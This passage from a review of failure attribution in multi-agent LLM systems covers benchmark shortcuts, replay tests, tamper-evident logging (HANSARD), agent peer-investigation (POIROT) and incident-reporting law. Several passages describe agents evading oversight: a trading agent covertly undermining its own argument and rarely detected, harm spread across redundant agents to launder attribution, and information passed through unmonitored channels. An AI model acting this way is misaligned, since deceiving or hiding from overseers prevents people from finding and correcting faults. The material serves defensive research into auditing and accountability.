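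The advantage in speed is clearer. On one graphics processor, SOAP took 0.38 seconds for a short log and 0.76 for a long one. The same Qwen model took about 2 seconds to read a whole log and write an answer, and about 24 seconds with CHIEF. Only binary search was faster. StepFinder took 0.61 seconds per short log, compared with 2.92 for the fastest GPT-4o method. Jin and colleagues report at most 8 milliseconds for ReCast, but that excludes the time Qwen3.5-27B needs to read the run, which is probably most of the total.

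These times also leave out the work of making the training data. Three judges each read 1,496 failed runs, a total of 4,488 readings before ReCast diagnoses anything new. A developer with a few hundred failures would do better to send them straight to the judges. A tracer makes more sense for a company that has to check many thousands of runs, or can't send its logs to an outside model.

### What happens on an unfamiliar system?

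Tracers have rarely been tested on new systems. The runs used to train ReCast came from Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, the same systems that produced the Who&When and TraceElephant failures, and drew on the same collections of questions. For Who&When Pro and AFTraj-2K, ReCast was trained on part of each benchmark. Nobody has reported how a ReCast model trained on injected errors does on natural failures, which would be a useful check on its 91 per cent result.

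AgenTracer comes closer, because Magentic-One wasn't among its six training frameworks. It found 20.7 per cent of failing steps in Magentic-One's logs, compared with 35.6 per cent in new runs of general tasks from the frameworks it was trained on. Magentic-One's logs are unusually long, however, so the change of system may explain little of the drop.

The method in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* learns only from successful runs and flags steps that depart from the usual course of those runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues trained it on a single agent's tool-use runs and tested it on multi-agent failures. With Qwen3.5-9B, it found 16.7 per cent of failing steps in Who&When's short logs and 10.1 per cent in the long ones, both only about 5 percentage points better than guessing.

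SOAP held up better, with its accuracy on Who&When's short logs falling from 45.5 to 39.7 per cent, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, when the reference runs came from Magentic-One instead. But the researchers retuned the settings for each new target, using labels for half of that target's runs. Labelling even the 25 short logs used in the main experiment would take an expert about 11 hours, at the 27 minutes per log that the Who&When annotators needed. A developer who later replaces the agents or their models may have to repeat that work.

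## Do high attribution scores mean that the cause was found?

A program that always answers "step 1" would correctly place the orchestrator's omission in the museum trace without reading the log. On this trace, it would score as well as a judge that had followed the lost year through all five steps.

Two papers from October 2026 measured how much of the published accuracy could come from shortcuts like this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif) looked mainly at where in a run the labels tend to fall. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao) looked at clues in the text and at how benchmarks compute their scores.

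### Comparing a method with a rule that reads nothing

A positional baseline is a rule that always names the first, middle or last step. Naagarajan and Streif score all three rules on a benchmark and subtract the best rule's accuracy from the method's:

$$L = \text{Acc}(\text{method}) - \max\{\text{Acc}(\text{first}),\ \text{Acc}(\text{middle}),\ \text{Acc}(\text{last})\}.$$

They call $L$ the positional lift. The baseline can be computed from just the run lengths and the labelled step numbers, without running a model. If the labels were spread evenly over each run, all three rules would do no better than random guessing, and the lift would be accuracy minus chance.

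On Who&When's short logs, always naming the first step as the failing one, without reading the log, is right 15.9 per cent of the time. The best published method in the audit, RAFFLES, found 51.6 per cent of the failing steps, 35.7 points above that baseline. It uses a judge and several evaluators that each check one criterion. The weakest published result, from GPT-4o reading the whole log, is 12.5 per cent, 3.4 points below the baseline.

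| Method | Logs | Accuracy | Lift (points) | Clearly above the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Short | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B, answer given | Short | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Short | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B, no answer | Short | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best result in the original Who&When paper | Short | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
| CHIEF | Long | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
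| RAFFLES | Long | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B | Long | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Long | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best result in the original Who&When paper | Long | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

CORRECT gives the judge condensed lessons from traces people have already labelled. To test whether a method was clearly ahead, Naagarajan and Streif resampled the runs many times and recomputed the best rule each time. Six of the ten published results passed this test.

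Some of these advantages held up better than others when Luo and colleagues re-ran the methods. With three newer models and access to the right answers, RAFFLES found 47 to 51 per cent of failing steps in short logs, close to its published result. CORRECT found 48 to 53 per cent, more than its published result. CHIEF found only 10 to 14 per cent in the long logs with the two models they tried, about the same as always naming the last step (12.1 per cent).

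The size of the lift also depends on which rules that ignore the log are allowed as the baseline. On the short logs, always naming the *second* step is right 26.0 per cent of the time. If that rule is the baseline, the best result in the original Who&When paper falls just below it. RAFFLES, AgenTracer-8B and CORRECT stay above it, although Naagarajan and Streif didn't repeat their significance tests with this stricter baseline.

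Current models score well above both baselines. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 found 46.4 per cent of failing steps in the short logs just by reading the whole log, and 55.2 per cent with the paper's own method. In that method, one agent maps what each part of the run took from earlier parts, and another follows those links back, checking them against the log.

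### Failures labelled where the agent gave up

Naagarajan and Streif also built a benchmark from τ-bench, in which a single agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop. On three of its sets of failures, a rule that always names the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time, more often than any method they tried.

The last-step rule does so well mostly because of how the labels were chosen. Most of these failures are omissions, in which the agent stops or hands the customer to a human without making the requested change. Since no action ruined the task, the convention is to label the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. Some runs are also extremely short. In 14 of the 34 airline failures by Llama-3.1-8B, the agent took only one action, so the first step was also the last. Qwen2.5-7B more often failed by making a harmful change, and the last-step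 rule was right on only 15 per cent of its airline failures.

Canale and Soulis say the range of 67 to 96 per cent holds for existing benchmarks generally. That claim is too broad, because the range comes from three sets of single-agent failures, most of which are omissions.

Telling a judge about the convention for omissions raised its accuracy from 41 to 85 per cent on one set and from 5 to 31 per cent on another, but it was still less accurate than the last-step rule (88 and 67 per cent).

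#### How often replay confirms a decisive step

Naagarajan and Streif checked every point in 596 failed runs by Llama-3.1-8B to see how many runs had a step that made success impossible. At each point, a program applied the correct actions and tested whether the database could still reach the right final state. They confirmed a step as decisive if success was possible before it and impossible after it.

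The program confirmed one in only 66 of the 596 failures, or 11.1 per cent. The share varies enormously with the agent and the task:

| Agent | Tasks | Failures | Decisive step confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | Airline | 30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shop | 442 | 2.3% |
| CoderForge-32B | Software repair | 198 | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Airline | 154 | 36.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Shop, newer version | 60 | 63.3% |
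| GPT-4.1 | Telecoms support | 199 | 87.4% |

On 38 failures where the step that caused the failure was confirmed, the best rule for guessing that step from its position was right 44.2 per cent of the time, and random guessing was right 42.5 per cent of the time. Both figures are high because the runs are so short. When the label marks such a step, guessing by position is hardly better than guessing at random.

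The other 530 failures may still have had causes. The test looks for the moment when success became impossible, much like Chen and colleagues' inevitability rule. An agent that gives up too early may never reach such a moment, even if correcting an earlier misunderstanding might have led it to finish the job. The museum team changed nothing permanently, so a new search could have rescued the run at any point before submission. The test would therefore confirm no step before submission, even though losing the year at step 1 plainly mattered.

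The share of failures that count as beyond rescue also depends heavily on the criterion. For the software-repair agent, the share was 7.6 per cent when the criterion was that the repaired program no longer passed its tests, and 52.4 per cent when it was only that the reference repair could no longer be applied to the code. All of these runs involve a single agent, so the share for teams is unknown.

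### Injected errors that give themselves away

Shortcuts other than position are also possible, and Xu and Gao propose four tests for them. In the first, input restriction, a simple program tries to predict the label from only a small part of each run.

A classifier based on word frequencies found the injected error in all 311 Who&When Pro runs from ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text-based game. Each run has 30 steps and one such error. The classifier scored each step without access to the task or the other steps, and picked the step with the highest score. It was always tested on tasks that it hadn't trained on. On 3,276 runs from another system, smolagents, it found 95.2 per cent of the errors from the agent's written reasoning alone.

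In one ALFAgent run, the agent notes at step 7 that a drawer doesn't contain the book it is looking for. At step 8, it says the book has been accounted for and heads for the sofa to put it down. A reader would normally need step 7 to know that step 8 is false, but the classifier picked step 8 without using step 7. Among the words it relied on most were "already", "so" and "now". Xu and Gao can't tell whether the mistakes are just obvious from the wording of the faulty steps or whether the wording contains traces of how the mistakes were injected.

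The place where the written reasoning stops is an even more obvious clue. Who&When Pro injects an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt. In the ALFAgent data, the later steps contain no written reasoning, so the reasoning stops exactly at the error in 310 of the 311 runs.

#### Moving the clue

A clue in the data doesn't prove that judges use it. Xu and Gao test for this by moving the clue, leaving the error where it is, and checking whether the judge's answers change. They call this test cue following. In this case, they had DeepSeek V4 Pro write a plausible sentence of reasoning for every step after the error, so that the reasoning continued to the end of the run.

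| Judge | Original runs | Reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the labels | 99.7% | 64–69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the labels | 99.7–100% | 1–2% |

The judges trained on ALFAgent labels lost 31 to 99 points, while those without that training lost at most 9. Judging by the original runs alone, a developer would have chosen the 1.5-billion-parameter model over GPT-4.1, although the small model was nearly useless once the reasoning no longer stopped at the error.

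At most 8.4 per cent of the trained judges' answers moved to the new last step with reasoning, so the judges hadn't simply learned to name that step. Most of the lost answers moved to other late steps. Adding even a generic sentence after the error lowered the judges' accuracy by 1 to 59 points, but adding it before the error didn't lower the accuracy of the two trained judges tested. The judges had apparently come to depend on the change in the log at the point of the error.

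These results make ReCast's 91.4 per cent on Who&When Pro much less impressive. More than half of the benchmark's text runs come from smolagents, where the word classifier found 95 per cent of errors by looking at one step at a time. Neither audit tested ReCast, so it may do more than recognise injected text, but we can't tell from its score.

Random guessing is also too easy a comparison on this benchmark. A rule that names either the last step or the one before it, depending on the system, is right on 51.4 per cent of all 6,257 text runs. The three 2026 models that read whole logs in Jin and colleagues' smaller sample scored 21 to 33 per cent. A model that reads the log can also give nearly the same answers as a positional rule. GPT-4.1 named the final step in 744 of 748 runs from the video agent EVA and scored 53.6 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent for always naming the final step.

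### When the choice of failures or metric decides the ranking

AFTraj combines injected and natural failures. On its 163 test failures, GPT-4.1 and a word classifier that sees one turn at a time were each right 82 times. To check whether they were right about the same failures, Xu and Gao measured GPT-4.1's residual accuracy, which is its accuracy on the failures that the classifier got wrong. GPT-4.1 got 46 of those 81 right, or 56.8 per cent. It could therefore do something that the classifier couldn't, but it also got 46 failures wrong that the classifier got right.

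The remaining test, aggregation, keeps every prediction fixed and changes how the benchmark combines them. Splitting AFTraj by source explains the tie:

| Method | All | Natural failures (55) | Injected failures (108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| One-turn word classifier | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |

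The mix also decides which method comes top. If injected failures make up a share $w$ of the test, the probe's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro, in percentage points, is

$$13.89\,w - 23.64\,(1-w),$$

which is positive only when $w$ is above 63.0 per cent. The released test has 66.3 per cent. With slightly fewer injected failures, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have come first. A developer cares about failures that agents produce themselves, and on those it was ahead by more than 23 points.

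The type of task may explain part of this difference, because all the coding failures are injected, while most of the tool-use failures are natural. Among the 68 tool-use failures alone, the probe scores 8.5 points higher on injected failures than on natural ones, down from 47 points across all tasks. A gap of 8.5 points is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

On Aegis, which asks for the set of faulty agents, the metric matters more than the mix. Blaming every agent in the conversation scored 49.2 per cent on micro-F1, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0. Micro-F1 balances the share of accusations that are right (precision, $P$) against the share of faulty agents found (recall, $R$), pooled over all conversations:

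$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Blaming every agent tells a developer nothing about which one caused the failure, but its high recall (70.2 per cent) offsets its low precision (37.8 per cent). Recall is below 100 per cent because some names in the labels don't match any agent in the conversation. On the measure that requires exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7 per cent and blaming everyone scores 1.5 per cent.

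### Inflated scores and real skill

The audits show that a method can get some high scores without working out what went wrong, but not that judges are unable to work it out. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept most of their accuracy when Xu and Gao moved the clue in ALFAgent, and several published methods beat the positional rules on Who&When by a wide margin.

A low or negative lift is weak evidence that a judge lacks skill. A perfect judge could gain only 4 points where the last-step rule is right 96 per cent of the time. A model can also score below its ability because of how the log is laid out. Claude Sonnet 4 found 20.6 per cent of failing steps in Who&When's raw short logs, less than 5 points above the usual baseline. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information about the run, the model found 48.4 per cent.

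Some judges still do well after the correction. Naagarajan and Streif tested two fairly small models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a written mathematical solution. Both models beat the positional rules on all four sets of problems. On agent runs, none of the methods they ran themselves kept a statistically clear advantage, but those methods mostly used older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B.

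A high lift doesn't prove that a method found the cause, either. The word classifier would have a very large lift on the ALFAgent runs, where naming the first step is right in only 26 of 311 cases and naming the second-to-last step is right in only 2. The positional correction wouldn't remove the classifier's shortcut, which depends on words rather than position. Researchers therefore need to check for both positional and wording shortcuts.

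A method that uses no shortcuts may still predict labels well without finding the cause. Canale and Soulis scored the diagnoses of 13 models by whether they repaired the run. The resulting ranking was only loosely related to how often each model chose the step that the others favoured (a rank correlation of 0.43).

### What a trustworthy result should report

A report of a method's accuracy should include the number of runs, the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the log, and a confidence interval for the difference. On Who&When's short logs, for example, RAFFLES was correct in 51.6 per cent of 126 runs, 35.7 points above always naming the first step (95 per cent interval 25 to 46). The report should also list the rules considered, since adding "always name the second step" would reduce the difference by about 10 points. It should score injected and natural failures separately. If the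 method was trained on injected errors, the report should also include the score of a simple word classifier trained on the same data.

Readers also need to know how researchers defined the decisive error, how they treated omissions, and whether the method was given the correct answer or the agents' inputs. Researchers should publish how well annotators agreed before discussing their choices, as Chen and colleagues did, and, where replay is possible, the share of labels it confirmed.

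Totals over many runs need a baseline too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks in a collection of agent-safety tests reached the agent through responses from outside services. But 84.6 per cent of the tasks delivered their attack that way, so the first figure is not evidence of a particular weakness. Similarly, a report that the searcher caused most of a team's failures means little if the searcher took most of the steps.

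A claim about the cause of a particular failure needs stronger evidence than agreement with a label. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers restore the run, change only the suspected cause, let the same agent continue, and report how closely an unchanged restored run matches the live one. They would also accept a less demanding method, possibly a judge that only reads the log, if its developers had already published its error rate on a representative set of failures whose causes were confirmed by intervention.

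## What does an incident investigation need from failure attribution?

If the museum's team e-mails the €5 million figure to a funder, and the funder then cuts the museum's grant, several answers to who was responsible could be right. The orchestrator caused the error at step 1, but the best fix may be to change the verifier's prompt. The organisation that has to answer for the lost grant could be the museum, the company that built the team, or the company that supplied the model.

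### Why the cause doesn't settle who must answer

An agent can't pay compensation or lose a contract, so an investigator eventually has to connect the agent's failure to a person or organisation. The trace is little help with this. The orchestrator dropped the year, but an engineer wrote its prompt. A different engineer wrote the verifier's prompt and may have assumed that somebody else was checking dates. A museum employee released the figure because the log showed an approval, and the model's supplier knew nothing about the museum.

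Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, each may have done something too minor or too reasonable to deserve blame for the whole, so it can seem that nobody is responsible. Deciding who is responsible requires knowing what each person could foresee, had the power to stop and had agreed to do. If the company that built the team had promised figures that fit the user's question, it might be responsible for the failure even if every agent followed its instructions.

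*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for recording and investigating agent incidents that reports separately on causes, "responsibility" (each agent's share of the causal effect), and then accountability. For accountability, it follows the record of who delegated work to whom, from the agents back to people and organisations, and weighs what each could foresee and control. It doesn't produce a verdict, partly because a study with human participants found that no formal measure consistently matched people's judgments.

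Proving the cause can still decide a lawsuit. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume causation in some cases unless the defendant disproved it, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What to record before an incident

An investigator can't recover information that nobody recorded. For the museum, these records would matter:

| Record | What it could settle |
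|---|---|
| Each agent's inputs and outputs | Whether the analyst saw the user's question |
| Identities and delegations | Which company ran each agent, and for whom |
| Tool calls and replies | What the searcher's source listed that day |
| Versions of models, prompts and tools | Whether somebody has changed the verifier's prompt since |
| Approvals by people | Who released the figure, and what they had in front of them |
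| Protection against alteration | Whether somebody removed a message afterwards |

An approval is weak evidence of human control if the reviewer couldn't have stopped the action. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where the system can continue after a rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection blocks the next action. The log should therefore show what effect a rejection would have had, as well as who gave the approval.

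The need in the last row of the table is hard to meet because the agents under investigation often produce the record themselves. In HANSARD, separate programs called witnesses record every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and delegation. Each witness numbers its entries and gives each one a digital fingerprint that depends on the previous entry. Changing an old entry breaks the chain of fingerprints, and deleting one leaves a gap in the numbers. The witnesses regularly publish a fingerprint of the whole log, so nobody can rewrite it later without being detected.

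A log is complete only for the channels that the witnesses cover. An agent that passes information through an unmonitored file leaves no gap in the log. Before the system starts, the operator therefore signs a list of the channels that it does and doesn't record, so that a court can tell records that never existed from records that have gone missing. If the organisation that runs the witnesses is itself dishonest, investigators can only hope to catch it by comparing its log with another organisation's.

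HANSARD also stores agents' explanations of their own behaviour but doesn't treat them as evidence of causes. If the analyst wrote "I used the latest figure because the user wanted it", an investigator would have to explain that sentence like any other output.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Sardianos and colleagues grade findings by the evidence behind them.

| Grade | Evidence | What an investigator may conclude |
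|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story from reading the trace | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A protected log with proof that it is complete, from one witness | What the log recorded, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that test the cause and state their uncertainty | That something caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus agreement from independent witnesses in different organisations | That a named person or organisation was behind it |

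A judge that reads an ordinary log and names the orchestrator supplies only E0 evidence, however well it scores on benchmarks. A finding above E0 requires a log that was protected before the incident, and E3 also requires standing agreements between organisations. Sardianos and colleagues expect most real investigations to stop at E1. This restriction seems useful, because a company could otherwise blame a supplier on the basis of its own log.

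### Why two agents can each score zero

To measure an agent's effect, HANSARD replays the run without it and lets the others adapt. If $P(\text{harm})$ is the chance of harm in faithful replays of the run, the effect of agent $X$ is

$$v(X) = P(\text{harm}) - P(\text{harm} \mid X \text{ removed}).$$

Suppose two searchers each write 500,000 to a shared file, and an ordinary program multiplies the figure in the file by €10 and e-mails the result. If we remove either searcher, the other still supplies 500,000 and the wrong figure goes out, so each scores 0. If we remove both, the file is empty and nothing goes out, so the pair scores 1. This is the arsonists' problem from earlier. Somebody could exploit it by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them makes no difference, which Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering.

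Their way of detecting it is to compare the effect of removing all $n$ agents together, $v_{\text{all}}$, with the sum of their individual effects:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{v(X_1) + v(X_2) + \cdots + v(X_n)}{v_{\text{all}}}.$$

For the two searchers, $\rho = 1 - (0+0)/1 = 1$, the highest possible value, which means the combination caused the harm although neither agent was decisive. A Shapley calculation gives each searcher half of the effect.

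HANSARD can also hold parts of the original run fixed during a replay. If the second searcher was a backup that never acted, the investigator can keep it inactive, and removing the first searcher then prevents the harm. But if both searchers wrote to the file, removing the first while holding the second one's entry fixed leaves 500,000 in place. Neither searcher then counts as a cause by itself under the test, so the investigator has to rely on $\rho$ or test the pair together.

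Unfortunately, $\rho$ is easy to mislead. Replace the ordinary program with an analyst agent, whose removal also prevents the e-mail. The analyst scores 1, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{0+0+1}{1} = 0,$$

and the sign of redundancy disappears, although the searchers behaved exactly as before. Most teams contain some agent that everything passes through, so this could happen often. Calculating $\rho$ for the two searchers alone would fix it here, but an investigator would need to know which agents to group. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the measure behaves in such mixed teams. It could also raise false alarms, because engineers often duplicate agents for reliability.

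Removing an agent also tests something different from correcting its mistake. The analyst would score 1 even if it had done its job perfectly, because there would be no report without an analyst. A high score shows that the harm depended on the agent's participation, but an investigator still has to find out whether the agent did anything wrong.

HANSARD is so far only a design. Its creators report no experiments and don't know whether companies could afford the recording and the replays. Replay also has the limits described earlier, and they recommend withholding grade E2 where a supplier changes a hosted model without notice.

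### Can the agents investigate one another?

In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), the agents that may have caused a failure also investigate it. A language model outside the team first lists every component that could have caused the failure, including devices, software and people. Each agent then reviews the log and writes a report on its own behaviour and that of the others. In the full version, the agents read one another's reports and ask questions. Finally, each agent votes privately for one or more components, or for none.

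One test set consists of 121 of the short Who&When logs. The researchers made two more, RehabTeam and TradingAgents, by injecting faults. RehabTeam simulates a clinic where agents acting as a doctor, a head of rehabilitation and a physiotherapist plan therapy on a walking robot for children with cerebral palsy. The fault may come from an agent, from a false measurement by the robot, or from a parent who presses for too many sessions. Some runs contain two or five faults. In TradingAgents, twelve agents make investment decisions, and one agent is faulty in each run.

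The table gives the share of runs in which each method named exactly the right components. The single judge used the same model as the agents.

| Test | Model | Single judge | Votes without discussion | Votes after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6% | 55.4% | 57.9% |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5% | 47.9% | 53.7% |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| RehabTeam | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3% | 63.3% | 42.0% |
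| | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 46.7% | 29.3% |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 30.7% | 18.7% |
| TradingAgents | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 66.7% |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Voting without discussion beat the single judge in all nine comparisons, eight of them by a statistically significant margin. Where the researchers counted all tokens, voting used roughly 5 to 23 times as many as the single judge.

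Discussion made attribution less accurate in both simulated settings. The trading runs contained a harmless oddity, a data feed with financial results from after the simulated date. Agents that voted without seeing the other reports mostly ignored it. After reading that other agents suspected the analyst who used the feed, many kept the real culprit on their list and added that analyst. With DeepSeek, reading the reports cut accuracy by 49 points, and letting the agents question one another restored only 30. Investigators who use agents as witnesses should therefore take each statement separately, as they would with people.

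Writing a report first also helped DeepSeek look beyond the agents. In runs where the parent was the only fault, it never blamed the parent when the agents voted straight from the log, but it blamed the parent in all ten runs when they wrote reports first. For the robot, the score rose from one in ten to ten in ten. However, the label shows only where the error entered, and a court might well hold the clinic accountable for giving in to the parent.

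The comparison favours POIROT in one respect, because the researchers give it the number of real faults, which no investigator would have, and it names that many components. The single judge apparently isn't given this number, and its answer is wrong if it names one component too many. Knowing the number also makes guessing easier. The paper puts the chance of a lucky guess in RehabTeam below 0.8 per cent, but the chance is 14 per cent for somebody who knows that exactly one of the seven components is faulty.

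The judge's scores on Who&When are also surprisingly low. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, directly prompted models named the right agent in 57 to 67 per cent of short logs, roughly matching or exceeding POIROT. The test sets and models differ, but POIROT's advantage over a well-prompted judge may be smaller than it appears in the table.

An agent that hides its fault is harder to identify. In one trading scenario, a researcher agent appeared to argue for an investment while undermining the argument. After discussion, the agents identified it in only 3 of 51 runs. This supports HANSARD's case for distrusting agents' own accounts. An investigator should probably treat POIROT's votes as leads and test them by replay.

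### What the law requires

Current laws are mostly about reporting an incident quickly, and they don't require anyone to identify the agent that caused it.

| Rule | Who it covers | Deadline or duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report within 15 days of discovery | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
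| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Report as soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident | August 2026, but see below |
| EU AI Act, logging | High-risk systems | Record events and keep the logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A company that builds an agent team on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer, so the reporting duty doesn't apply to it. The incidents also have to be extreme, so the museum's lost grant would not qualify. Reportable incidents include deaths or injuries after the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and some disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. One category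 requires no actual harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

Attribution matters under the California law because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm. After a disaster involving an agent team, the model's developer might have to decide whether the model or the surrounding system was at fault, and the law's definitions include no test for this. The incident report needs only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

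The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same four items. Both states give a developer only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's duties also fall on developers of frontier models, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's rules come closer to covering companies that build agent teams. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* describes a "provider" as whoever develops a high-risk system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. That could be a company whose agents all run on another company's model. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider must report once it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It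 therefore has to connect the harm to the system as a whole, which is much easier than finding the step that caused it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that the reporting duty passes to the organisation using the system if it can't reach the provider within 24 hours. A separate duty covers developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

Most of this will have little effect for now. In July 2026, the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, including the logging duties, partly because the technical standards were late (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October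 2026. The clinic's walking robot would probably fall under the later date. The amended *Article 113* doesn't appear to postpone incident reporting, but that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed too.

Once the logging rules apply, operators will have to keep logs for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider that short, since intruders can stay hidden for longer and lawsuits can take years. They suggest keeping a log's fingerprints for years, even after deleting its contents. The fingerprints could prove that a surviving copy was genuine, but they couldn't be used to recover a deleted message.

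Outside investigators will also learn little from the American reports. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, and the yearly summary that New York's regulator must produce from 2028 will contain only anonymised and aggregated incident information.
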